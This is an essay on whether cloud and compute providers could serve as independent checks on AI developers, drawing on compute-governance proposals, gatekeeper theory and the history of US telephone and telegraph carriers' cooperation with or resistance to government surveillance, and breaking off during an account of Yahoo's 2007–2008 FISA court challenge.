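# Cloud and compute providers as independent checks on AI development

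## What would it mean for a cloud provider to act as a check on AI development?

Cloud providers run large data centres and rent out the computers in them over the internet. Most developers of advanced AI are among their customers, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and few developers own enough of them. A provider knows who its customers are and roughly how much computing power they use, and it can cut off their access. Researchers and governments have therefore proposed that providers watch for dangerous or unlawful AI projects and report or stop them. Providers could also use their position to check governments, by refusing to hand over a customer's data or shut the customer down when a government has no legal grounds for asking.

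In constitutional law, a check is a body that can stop another body from acting and does not answer to it. Cloud providers clearly have some power to stop AI developers, but it is much less clear whether they are independent enough of developers and governments to use that power well.

### From the chip to the user

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It reaches the public through a chain of companies. A chip designer such as Nvidia has its chips made in a specialised factory. A data-centre owner supplies land, electricity, cooling and network connections. A cloud company installs the chips and rents them to an AI developer, which uses them first to train a model and then to run it for users. Users deal with the developer and usually don't know who owns the data centre that processes their questions.

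One deal from 2026 shows nearly the whole chain. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent computing power from the cloud company Lambda for six years for $35 billion, according to Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*. The data centre is a roughly 350-megawatt site in Texas. A separate company, Hut 8, is developing the site, and Lambda will fill it with Nvidia chips, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026). If each chip draws two to three kilowatts, a rough figure that includes its share of cooling and networking, the site would run more than 100,000 chips.

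AI developers rent computing capacity mostly to avoid the upfront cost of building it. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion in October 2026. At that price, the Texas site would cost around $17.5 billion to build. Anthropic will pay more than that over six years, but its payments average just under $6 billion a year, and someone else has to find the land and power.

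In arrangements like this, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw computing power and runs its own software on it. Paying for access to a finished chatbot is different because the seller controls the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed proposal for giving cloud companies a part in AI regulation, excludes such services from its definition of a compute provider. The definition does include companies that own data centres and use them only for their own AI work, because otherwise a large technology firm could escape the rules by calling its use internal.

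The companies that rent out compute fall roughly into two groups. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are the largest cloud companies and sell all kinds of computing. Neoclouds, such as Lambda and CoreWeave, are newer and mainly rent out AI chips. The contracts vary enormously in size. Cohere, a smaller AI developer, is renting dedicated chips from Boost Run for $525.6 million over five years, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*. Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day), signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

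Some companies that provide compute also develop AI models. The AI developer xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and by May it had begun renting large amounts of capacity to Anthropic and Google (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). Both customers build models that compete with xAI's. Google is also a provider itself, and rents compute to Anthropic.

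The customer on the contract is also not always the one using the servers. Some AI developers have rented more servers than they need and are now renting out the extra ones through brokers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, from December 2026. A provider may therefore check its customer's identity carefully and still not know who is training a model on its servers.

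### Why regulators look at compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone with a copy can make more, whereas chips are physical objects. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) build their case in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* on this difference. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it happens in big buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Regulators can count chips and measure how fast they calculate, so a law can set a numerical threshold and an inspector can check whether a developer has passed it. Two companies cannot both hold the same chip, so a government or supplier can withhold it. Very few companies can design the most advanced chips, make them, or house them in quantity.

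A cloud provider can withhold computing power more precisely than a chip manufacturer can. Once a manufacturer has sold and shipped a chip, it has little say over what the buyer does with it. A cloud provider keeps the chip and can limit or end one customer's access without affecting other customers, though its contracts may limit when it can do so. Anthropic's agreement with Lambda runs for six years, while SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google allow termination on ninety days' notice after an initial period, according to Cape Fear Advisors. To withdraw service on safety grounds, a provider needs either a clause that permits it or a law that overrides the contract.

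Compute is also an imprecise tool for controlling AI, as advocates of using it admit. Better algorithms and chips keep lowering the amount of computing needed for any given ability, so a rule that catches every dangerous model one year may miss some a few years later. Some risky models need relatively little compute to begin with. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. A threshold low enough to catch specialised models of that size would also cover a great many harmless ones. Heim and colleagues also warn that control over compute could be used to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments. The power to stop reckless training runs could also be used to block lawful ones that somebody in power dislikes.

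### Reporting on customers and shielding them

That danger is the reason to keep two roles separate. In the reporting role, a provider watches its customers on behalf of a regulator and reports or cuts off those who break the rules. In the shielding role, it protects its customers from the government by insisting on lawful process, such as a warrant or court order, before it hands over data or withdraws service.

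Governments have often given companies the reporting role. Airlines check passengers' identities and must sometimes refuse to let them board. Banks keep records of their customers and act against money laundering, and cloud companies must already report child sexual abuse material. Heim and colleagues cite these as precedents for their scheme, in which providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2019) describes how governments require some of the largest firms in other industries to police their business partners. Facebook, for example, monitors the privacy safeguards of app developers, and Exxon reviews environmental standards on offshore oil platforms.

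The shielding role also has a history, since telephone and telegraph companies have at times played it for their subscribers. A provider suited to this role examines government requests carefully and consults its lawyers before responding, which takes nearly the opposite temperament from the prompt cooperation that makes a provider good at reporting.

Suppose a law requires providers to report every training run above a certain size, and a developer begins such a run while suing the government over a cancelled contract. The provider must send the regulator the developer's name, the number of chips and the date the run began, with no judge involved. A provider shielding its customer from the government would withhold those records until it received a court order, so it could not also comply with the reporting duty. Now suppose the regulator declares the run unlawful and orders the provider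 to end it. A provider shielding its customer would ask which statute gives the regulator that power, and might go to court while the run continued. If the developer is building something dangerous, the law was meant to prevent exactly that delay.

How often the two roles conflict depends on how much a provider must report without being asked. Heim and colleagues think that in many cases providers should release their records only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. They would still let regulators require reports in advance in some cases, such as a large training run. The fewer cases in which regulators can do this, the more information a provider can shield.

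### Independent of whom?

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) sets out a general model from political science for companies in this position. It adds an intermediary to the usual two parties in regulation, the regulator who makes the rule and the target who must follow it. An intermediary is any actor that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect the target's behaviour, such as an auditor, a certification body, a campaign group or another government. Regulators turn to intermediaries for things they lack themselves, such as expertise or access to the target's premises. In AI regulation, the government would be the regulator, the developer the target and the cloud provider the intermediary.

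Adding a third party also creates new ways for regulation to fail. A target can come to dominate the intermediary that should be monitoring it, particularly when the target pays the intermediary's fees and can take its business elsewhere. A regulator can also dominate the intermediary, which leaves the target little reason to trust the intermediary. Calling a cloud provider an independent check therefore raises the question of what it is supposed to be independent of, and there are at least three answers.

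To act as a check, a provider would need to be independent of the developer it hosts, among others. It has this independence if the developer cannot punish it for an unwelcome report. Lambda would find that hard to claim, with $35 billion depending on one customer at one site. Cloud companies and the developers they host often have investment ties, which can make the dependence worse.

A provider may also depend on the government. If it sells heavily to public agencies, or needs official permission to export chips or build power lines, it has reason to go along with a request it could have fought in court, even if that request isn't a legal order.

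The last is the provider's own commercial interest, which can distort its judgement even when nobody is pressuring it. This will usually favour leniency, because the provider wants to keep a paying customer, but it can also favour strictness. SpaceX develops AI and rents chips to two of its rivals, so it would gain from a safety finding that delayed their training, whether or not the finding was sound.

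A provider can have one of these kinds of independence and lack another. A hyperscaler with a very large number of customers may not much fear losing any single AI developer but still rely heavily on government contracts. Remedies can also replace one dependence with another. If a government paid providers to monitor their customers, the providers would depend less on developers and more on the government. The reporting role depends most on independence from the developer, and the shielding role on independence from the state. A provider that decides based on its own profits will be unreliable in both roles.

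### Kraakman's test for a gatekeeper

Independence alone does not make a third party worth recruiting. Lawyers have a test for that, which grew out of work on accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, wrote about liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. An accountant who refuses to sign a company's books is the standard case, since without the signature the company may be unable to sell its shares. Kraakman set four conditions for forcing someone into this position, quoted in full by Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. In plain words they are these:

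1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a government can realistically impose on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. The third party has too little reason of its own to step in.
3. The third party can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could take its business.
4. Legal rules can get the third party to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

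Kraakman also counted the costs that gatekeeping imposes on innocent people, such as honest clients who face more suspicion and more paperwork.

A frontier developer is a rich company with a known address, so a government can fine it or sue it. The argument for adding cloud providers as gatekeepers is stronger where the developer is out of the law's reach, or where the harm could be so large that no company could pay for it afterwards. Heim and colleagues think controls in advance are justified in the second case.

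Cloud providers may have little incentive to act as a check. Gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, according to *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010). A cloud provider does benefit, because customers pay the same for an unlawful training run as for a lawful one. Providers may also have a legal reason not to check what their customers do. In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy to the demanding standard of a publisher over an allegedly defamatory message on one of its bulletin boards, because Prodigy had undertaken to screen what its subscribers posted. CompuServe, a competitor that the courts believed did no screening, had won a similar case in 1991. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision by statute, but a provider's lawyers might still worry that a company that starts checking its customers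 may be held responsible for what it misses.

The reliability of this check depends on the rest of the market. A provider's refusal prevents nothing if the developer can go to a competitor, rent spare servers through a broker, or build its own data centre. Some kinds of detection should be cheap because providers already collect billing and usage records, but finding out what a customer's code does is much harder.

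The cost also depends on which role the law assigns the gatekeeper. Kraakman distinguished between whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence what it does. Cloud providers could plausibly act as whistleblowers or bouncers. With a customer like Anthropic, they also have the long, close relationship of a chaperone, but they do not normally read the customer's code the way an accountant reads a client's books.

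All of this measures how well a provider would perform the reporting role, but it has little to do with shielding. Traditional gatekeeping theory treats the people subject to gatekeeping as possible wrongdoers and pays little attention to their rights, a gap that Laidlaw set out to fill for the internet. The gap matters for cloud providers because a company could meet all of Kraakman's conditions and still hand over any customer the government named. Judging the shielding role also requires asking whether the provider has the legal means to refuse a government and enough reason to use them.

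## When did telephone and telegraph carriers protect their subscribers?

Telephone and telegraph companies have carried Americans' private messages for well over a century, and government agencies have often wanted to read them. The carriers' history is therefore evidence of whether private companies can shield their customers from the state. Carriers sometimes objected, and a handful of objections kept subscribers' records out of government hands. But the largest known surveillance programmes ran for years with the carriers' help.

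### The brief against wiretapping

The best evidence in the carriers' favour is a 1928 Supreme Court brief in which AT&T, two regional telephone companies and the trade association of the independent ones supported a group of bootleggers. Federal agents had secretly tapped telephone lines to gather evidence against Roy Olmstead, who ran a bootlegging business in Seattle during Prohibition. Prosecutors charged him and 90 others in 1925, according to the Federal Judicial Center. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether using the tapped conversations in court violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, or the Fifth, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

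In *Motion of counsel for The Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Company*, Rupp, Bracelen and colleagues argued that a telephone system exists to let two people far apart talk as privately as if they were in the same room, so anyone who taps the line violates the property rights of both callers and of the company. They compared a wiretapper to an agent who slips into a house without a warrant, reads a letter and copies it. The courts already protected sealed letters in the mail, and the lawyers saw no reason to treat calls differently.

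The lawyers also worried about scale. A tap on one line picks up everyone who calls it, and the Bell System then connected more than 18 million telephones. Compared with wiretapping, they wrote, the general warrants of earlier times were "the puniest instruments of tyranny and oppression". Twenty-eight states had already made wiretapping a crime, but the lawyers thought criminal laws would not be enough if judges kept admitting wiretap evidence.

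The Supreme Court rejected the companies' position in Olmstead by five votes to four. Congress gave them part of what they wanted in 1934, when section 605 of the Communications Act barred anyone who handles a call or telegram from disclosing it, and the Court overruled Olmstead in 1967. The companies' brief became so obscure that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications network providers opposed government surveillance—in 1928* reports finding no copy online.

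It is weak evidence of how carriers behave under pressure, though. The agents had tapped the lines in secret, and nothing in the brief suggests that they had asked the companies for help. The companies were defending their product against an intruder. A carrier that receives a request has a harder choice, because the official making it can appeal to patriotism and may have contracts to award.

### Thirty years of telegrams

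During the Second World War, military censors could see all international telegrams, and military intelligence received copies of the foreign ones it wanted. This arrangement was due to end with the war, but the Army wanted to keep it. In August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York to ask ITT, Western Union and RCA, which carried most of the traffic, to let it continue. The representatives had no warrant, and section 605 appeared to forbid what they were proposing.

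The fullest account is the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, from the 1975 and 1976 Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies. An ITT official first refused "very definitely and finally" to cooperate. The government representatives then persuaded a vice president at Western Union. On August 21 they returned to ITT and suggested to another executive that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT's president agreed the same day. All three companies made their cooperation depend on the Attorney General's view of whether it was legal.

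The telegraph companies' own lawyers had uniformly advised against taking part. The executives were apparently willing to ignore this advice if the Attorney General, Tom Clark, would protect them from the consequences. They also worried that the telegraph workers' union would find out and make the programme public. The committee found no document showing that Clark promised them protection, but by October all three companies had joined. The programme was later codenamed SHAMROCK.

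The companies stayed nervous for a few years. In December 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that this promise could not bind future administrations. In 1948 his office tried to get Congress to legalise the arrangement. A Senate committee approved the amendment, but not unanimously, and Forrestal's representative preferred dropping it to having senators debate it publicly. The companies asked for assurances again in 1949, and the Church Committee later found no sign that they asked after that.

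By then SHAMROCK had become routine. The National Security Agency (NSA), which took it over in 1952, never told the companies what it was extracting from the telegrams, and they never asked. The few people at each company who knew about the arrangement were mostly mid-level managers, who assumed that somebody had checked it at the start. Some employees in Washington thought the copies were going to the FBI.

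The way each company handed over its telegrams affected how many the government received and how easily it could search them. The Army had suggested that RCA's employees pick out the foreign messages. An RCA official did not want employees involved and instead supplied all the international traffic on paper tape, which government staff sorted by hand. Western Union had its own employees select and film the messages, and gave up much less. When RCA moved to magnetic tape in the early 1960s, the NSA could search all of RCA's international traffic by computer and pull out telegrams sent by Americans on its "watch lists", which came to include antiwar and civil rights activists. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

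One company, Western Union International, eventually pushed back after an executive happened to find a microfilm machine on the transmission floor and asked what it was for. The executive recalled telling the NSA in about 1965 to put its request in writing, after which the agency took the machine away. NSA documents date the discovery to February 1968 and do not mention a removal. They describe a courier who told the company that he worked for the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The NSA kept receiving copies of telegrams to one country until 1972, when company officials "discovered" the practice again and stopped it.

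The Secretary of Defense ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, as congressional investigators were getting close to it. The NSA said that the programme had lost its intelligence value and that the risk of exposure had grown. The three companies had given up their customers' telegrams for up to 30 years without being legally compelled to. They said they had acted out of patriotism, and both they and the agency denied that any money or favours had changed hands. If that is true, it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that commercial independence will make a company resist.

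### When the law requires a carrier to help

In 1976 the New York Telephone Company resisted a judge's order to help the FBI attach pen registers to two telephones in an investigation of an illegal gambling business. A pen register records the numbers dialled from a line but not the conversation. The company identified the right wires but refused to lease the FBI the spare lines it needed to install the devices out of sight. The company suggested that the agents string their own cable from the apartment. They spent four days searching the neighbourhood and found nowhere to do so without alerting the suspects.

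The company argued that a court could order this kind of help only under the stricter wiretap statute. An appeals court partly agreed, and worried about the precedent of forcing unwilling third parties to work for the police. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in December 1977, relying on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their other orders effective. By five votes to four, the justices held that the company was close enough to the crime to owe some help because the suspects were using its lines. They also held that the burden on the company was small and that the FBI had no other practical way to carry out the surveillance. The majority noted that the company regularly used pen registers itself to check bills and detect fraud, which made it hard for the company to claim that it objected to the devices on principle.

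So a carrier could insist on a court order, but once a judge issued a valid one, it had little room to refuse. Congress went further in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994. The FBI feared that digital switches and mobile phones would make wiretaps impossible, and CALEA required carriers to build their networks so that wiretaps would work. A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's calls and the data on who called whom, and deliver both to the government at a location away from its premises. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for the changes.

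CALEA also gave carriers a small part in protecting subscribers. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, points out that the law prohibits interception without lawful authorisation as well as requiring carriers to help with lawful requests. Inside a carrier's switching premises, an interception can begin only with both a court order or other lawful authority and deliberate action by a carrier employee, so in principle the police cannot start a tap there on their own. The employee can check that the paperwork exists and matches the line, but has no power to reject a valid order as unwise. Such a check would have helped at Western Union in 1968.

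### AT&T and Qwest after September 2001

After the Church Committee's findings, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, which set up a secret court to approve spying inside the United States. Carriers could also assist without a court order in some circumstances if the Attorney General certified in writing that the law did not require one. So by 2001, a carrier that received an unusual request from the NSA knew what documents to ask for.

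AT&T became the best-known of the carriers that cooperated. In early 2006, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, came forward with company documents about a building in San Francisco. Klein said AT&T had installed splitters on its fibre-optic cables there, which sent a copy of the internet traffic into a locked room, 641A, that only people with NSA clearance could enter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had just sued AT&T on behalf of its customers, in Hepting v. AT&T. The government tried to stop the case, arguing that it would expose state secrets. Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss it in July 2006, writing that no reasonable company in AT&T's position could have believed that the alleged dragnet was legal.

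No court established what happened in Room 641A, because the case ended before trial. But NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked and *The New York Times* and ProPublica published in 2015 support the general claim that AT&T was very cooperative. In one, the NSA praised the company's "extreme willingness to help".

By contrast, Qwest, a telephone company that served 14 western states, resisted when the NSA asked for its customers' call records. *USA Today* reported this in May 2006, citing anonymous sources. According to the passage that EFF quoted, the agency's claim that it needed no court order troubled Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, and the company's lawyers asked the NSA to take its proposal to the FISA court. The NSA refused because the court "might not agree with them", according to one source in an excerpt that Daily Kos reproduced. For similar reasons, the agency also refused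 to get a letter of authorisation from the Attorney General's office.

According to the newspaper, NSA officials told Qwest that it was the only large carrier still holding out, much as the Army had told ITT in 1945. They also reportedly appealed to national security and hinted that a refusal might hurt Qwest's chances of winning more classified work. Nacchio resigned in 2002, and his successor ended the talks in late 2004. *USA Today* later said it could not confirm its report that Verizon and BellSouth had contracts to supply their records in bulk, so the report may have exaggerated how isolated Qwest was.

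It is much harder to establish whether the government punished Qwest. Nacchio claimed in court filings that the NSA first approached the company in February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks, and then retaliated by withholding lucrative contracts, according to LawFuel. The approach supposedly came at a meeting about Groundbreaker, a project to modernise the agency's computer systems. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* reported that the judge did not let Nacchio tell the jury everything that happened there.

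Nacchio had a strong motive to tell this story. Prosecutors said he had sold Qwest shares while hiding bad news about the company, and expecting large secret contracts would have explained his optimism. A jury convicted him of 19 counts of insider trading in April 2007. Henson (2007), in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*, reported that court papers unsealed that October contradicted his claim about lost contracts. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio’s trial, defense and conviction* adds that the contracts seem to have been too small to explain his optimism. CBS News' *Revenge Of The NSA?* also points out that companies lose government contracts for many reasons.

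Qwest's refusal is better supported than the claim that the government retaliated for it. Emptywheel's blog post *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) reviewed the available filings and found the retaliation claim unclear, but found no dispute that the NSA had made a request that Qwest's top lawyer considered illegal. Even if the government never took a contract away from Qwest, other companies could see that refusing might lose them government contracts.

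### Immunity after the fact

By 2008 carriers faced dozens of lawsuits over the surveillance. One of the statutes involved set minimum damages of $1,000 per customer, so a carrier that had unlawfully disclosed the records of ten million people could have owed $10 billion. The telegraph companies' lawyers had worried about this kind of threat in 1945.

Congress removed it in the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008, which required a judge to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified that one of several conditions held. The most important condition covered help a company gave between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007, in a programme the president had authorised to prevent terrorist attacks. The company needed to have received a written request saying that the president had authorised the programme and that officials had determined it was lawful, but the programme did not have to be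 lawful. The Attorney General could also certify that the company had never helped, and the judge's public ruling could not reveal which condition applied.

The judge could reject a certification only if it lacked substantial supporting evidence. Walker dismissed Hepting and the related cases in June 2009, an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

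The Senate Intelligence Committee had recommended immunity after reading the letters that carriers received. Every letter said that the president had authorised the activities. All but one said that the Attorney General had found them lawful, and the other cited the president's counsel instead. The committee argued that the companies had acted in good faith and might refuse lawful requests in future if they were ruined for cooperating this time. That is a fair point about people who had to decide within weeks of a terrorist attack and could not see the classified legal opinions.

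But immunity also changed what a carrier's general counsel would advise in the future. Qwest's caution had left it no better off in court than the companies that accepted the letters, which had lost nothing by doing so. Forrestal had been unable to promise the telegraph companies that a later administration would protect them, but after 2008 carriers had reason to expect that Congress would.

### Leaving the records with the carriers

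The NSA kept collecting call records. From May 2006 it did so under FISA court orders that required carriers to hand over records of practically all their customers' calls every day. In August 2013, two months after Snowden revealed the programme, a judge of that court noted that no company that received such an order had ever challenged it. One carrier challenged its order in January 2014, and the court rejected the challenge in March.

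Congress ended the bulk collection in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The new system is the closest precedent for a scheme in which cloud providers would hold records of their customers' computing use and a regulator could consult them with a judge's permission. It worked like this:

1. The government chose a specific search term, such as a telephone number, and gave the FISA court facts supporting a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to international terrorism.
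2. A judge approved the request. In an emergency the government could start first and apply within seven days.
3. The carriers searched their own records and sent the NSA the details of calls to and from that number. This was the first "hop".
4. The NSA took the numbers that had been in contact with the target and asked the carriers for their calls as well. This second hop needed no separate ruling on each number.
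5. The carriers went on supplying new records for up to 180 days, after which the government needed a renewal.

The records listed the phone numbers, time and length of each call. They did not include what was said or the subscribers' names or locations. Congress did not require carriers to keep records longer than they would have for their own business.

Subscribers made a real gain because the government no longer had its own copy of nearly everyone's calls. But the NSA still collected about 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, more than a billion in all. The 2018 total came from only 14 court orders aimed at 11 targets, or nearly 40 million records per target. It included many duplicates, since two carriers may record the same call, and numbers that businesses used for marketing. Orders also extended two hops from a target, so if a target is in contact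 with 100 numbers and each of those with 100 more, a single order can reach 10,000 telephones.

The system then broke down because some carriers sent the NSA records that contained errors. The agency took wrong numbers from the first hop, sent them back to the carriers for the second, and received the call records of people it had no authority to investigate. It could not reliably separate the good records from the bad, so in May 2018 it began deleting everything it had collected under the programme since 2015. Neither the court that had approved every order nor the carriers that had done the searching caught the problem in time.

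The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the results in a February 2020 report. The programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. Agents looked into a person after one of these reports and took no further action, and they opened an investigation after the other. The NSA had shut the programme down in early 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020.

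The low yield reflects the limits of call records as much as the design, because terrorists had moved to other ways of communicating. A register of large computing jobs might be more useful, since a developer cannot train a big model without running one. The errors are a more worrying precedent, because a cloud provider would also draw on billing and usage data it had collected for other purposes, and a regulator might act on mistakes in that data before anyone noticed them.

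### Somebody else uses the door

CALEA required carriers to maintain a way into their networks for lawful wiretaps. News emerged in 2024 that hackers had been inside those networks. Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese government, broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Charter, to gather phone records and intelligence on senior US officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile largely escaped because its security chief and three colleagues found the intruders early and physically cut the cable of a compromised machine.

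EPIC (2025) says the hackers succeeded by exploiting the systems that CALEA required carriers to build. That probably overstates the role of those systems, since the intruders also used ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government received a warning in 2022 about the "perilous" state of telecoms security. But the wiretap systems were certainly part of the damage. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests.

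This data is valuable to foreign spy services because it shows whom the Americans are watching. The government has also had trouble protecting it. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in one of its systems, which stores pen register data. The suspected China-linked breach probably exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance, according to Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). Moving records between the government and a company does not remove the risk of theft.

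In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against intruders. It withdrew the ruling that November. A law that let regulators monitor cloud data centres in real time would create the same risk of intrusion, and an intruder could learn who was training which large models, and where.

### What made a refusal work

In a more recent episode, two carriers received similar demands from the same prosecutor, which comes close to a controlled comparison. In 2023 Jack Smith, the special counsel investigating attempts to overturn the 2020 election, sought the call records of Republican members of Congress. Prosecutors can subpoena such records without a judge's approval, partly because of the third-party doctrine, under which information people give a company generally loses Fourth Amendment protection. Senators later identified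 84 subpoenas to AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile in the investigation, ten of which covered 20 current or former members of Congress, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Demands Answers from Telecom Companies*.

Verizon complied with the subpoenas. It said they were valid on their face and listed only phone numbers, not names, Fox News reported. AT&T asked Smith's office about the legal basis for seeking lawmakers' records. AT&T says the office did not pursue the matter and the company produced nothing. The Judiciary Committee's announcement contradicts this by listing AT&T among the companies that handed over records, but AT&T's account is more specific.

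Verizon produced lawmakers' subpoenaed call records without checking whose they were, so it does not seem to have considered whether to protect those customers. Its general counsel testified that in 2023 the company had no procedure for identifying lawmakers' numbers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Grassley says secret subpoenas for lawmakers’ call logs undercut congressional protections*. Verizon also had a contract that required it to notify the Senate, but it did not. It blamed "human error", and Senator Hyde-Smith's office published a list of questions that this explanation left unanswered. The subpoenas may well have been lawful. WCBM's *Phone companies grilled over subpoenaed lawmaker records during Jack Smith probe* reported that legal experts defended them at a hearing in February 2026.

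A carrier's objection clearly ended or prevented the government's access to its records about three times in this history: at Western Union International in 1972, at Qwest after 2001 and, if the company's account is right, at AT&T in 2023. There may be others, since a quiet refusal of a secret request leaves little trace. In each case, someone senior enough to refuse questioned the arrangement, and the government chose not to settle the matter by seeking a court order. When the government had an order, as with New York Telephone and the carrier that objected in 2014, the company lost.

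The carriers' real power was to make the government go to a judge. How well this protected subscribers depended on the judge, and the FISA court approved the bulk collection of call records for years. It also depended on whether the company's lawyers feared liability. In 1945, that fear led three companies to ask for the Attorney General's protection, but it stopped restraining them once they believed they were protected. Several internet companies later fought harder, which Alan Rozenshtein tries to explain with his theory of surveillance intermediaries, companies whose cooperation the government needs to obtain people's data.

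Even the successful refusals protected only some people. Qwest could withhold its records, but when a Qwest subscriber called an AT&T customer, AT&T might also have a record of the call. A cloud provider may be in a stronger position. If a developer trains a model in one company's data centre, no rival holds a second copy of the usage records, and a government that cannot get them from the provider would have to ask the developer.

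## Why did some intermediaries resist government demands while others complied?

In a theory published in 2018, law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the few companies that now hold most people's messages and files have the power to restrain surveillance, and financial and ideological reasons to do so. He had left the Justice Department a year earlier. He worked there on cybersecurity and foreign intelligence policy, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Alan Rozenshtein* page.

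Companies have a financial reason to resist, because customers, especially foreign ones, may leave a company they regard as an arm of the American government. In 2013 Snowden revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other internet companies. Forecasts of the resulting losses for US technology firms ranged from $35 billion to $180 billion, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?*, a 2018 chapter in the Harvard Law Review that tests Rozenshtein's account against several cases.

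Some of the resistance was ideological, because many people who run these companies or write their software distrust the state. *US Technology Companies and State Surveillance in the Post-Snowden Context* (Tréguer, 2018) quotes a Google security engineer who learned that the NSA had been collecting traffic between the company's data centres and announced that new encryption had "ruined" the agency's work. Lavabit, a small encrypted email service that Snowden used, is a clearer case because its founder acted against his financial interest. He closed the service in August 2013 instead of letting the FBI monitor it.

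Rozenshtein groups the companies' techniques under three headings:

- **Procedure and litigation.** The company refuses informal requests, insists on the right legal order, reads it narrowly, hands over the minimum and sometimes sues.
- **Technology.** It redesigns its products so that it has less to hand over, for example by encrypting data with keys that it does not hold.
- **Politics.** It publishes figures on government requests, lobbies Congress and appeals to the public. Fourteen large technology companies asked the Supreme Court to support stricter warrant rules for mobile phone data, and Verizon joined them despite the carriers' habit of going along with such requests, as Commsrisk noted.

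Much of a company's power to restrain the government comes from involving others, so it doesn't need to have the final say itself. It can sue to have a judge review a surveillance programme, or publicise the programme to bring it to Congress's attention. If foreign customers start leaving, officials responsible for trade and diplomacy have a reason to argue with the intelligence agencies.

### Yahoo in the secret court

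Yahoo's challenge to surveillance orders in 2007 and 2008 does not easily fit the financial explanation, because the case was classified and so Yahoo could not use it to win customers. The Protect America Act of 2007 let the government order companies to help it monitor people reasonably believed to be outside the United States, without a warrant for each target. Yahoo refused, and in November 2007 the government asked the FISA court to force it to comply.

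Yahoo argued mainly that the government's orders violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. People usually cannot sue over somebody else's rights, so the judge first had to decide whether a company could make this argument. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court held in April 2008 that it could. But the court also held that the orders were lawful, because they were reasonable and the warrant requirement had an exception for foreign intelligence.

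Secrecy made the next two weeks difficult for Yahoo's lawyers. The court ruled on April 25 but did not let them read the decision until April 29, and they could not take notes, according to Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*. They received a copy on May 5, and the government demanded an answer the same day. Four days later, the government asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt if the company kept refusing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2008) proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week.

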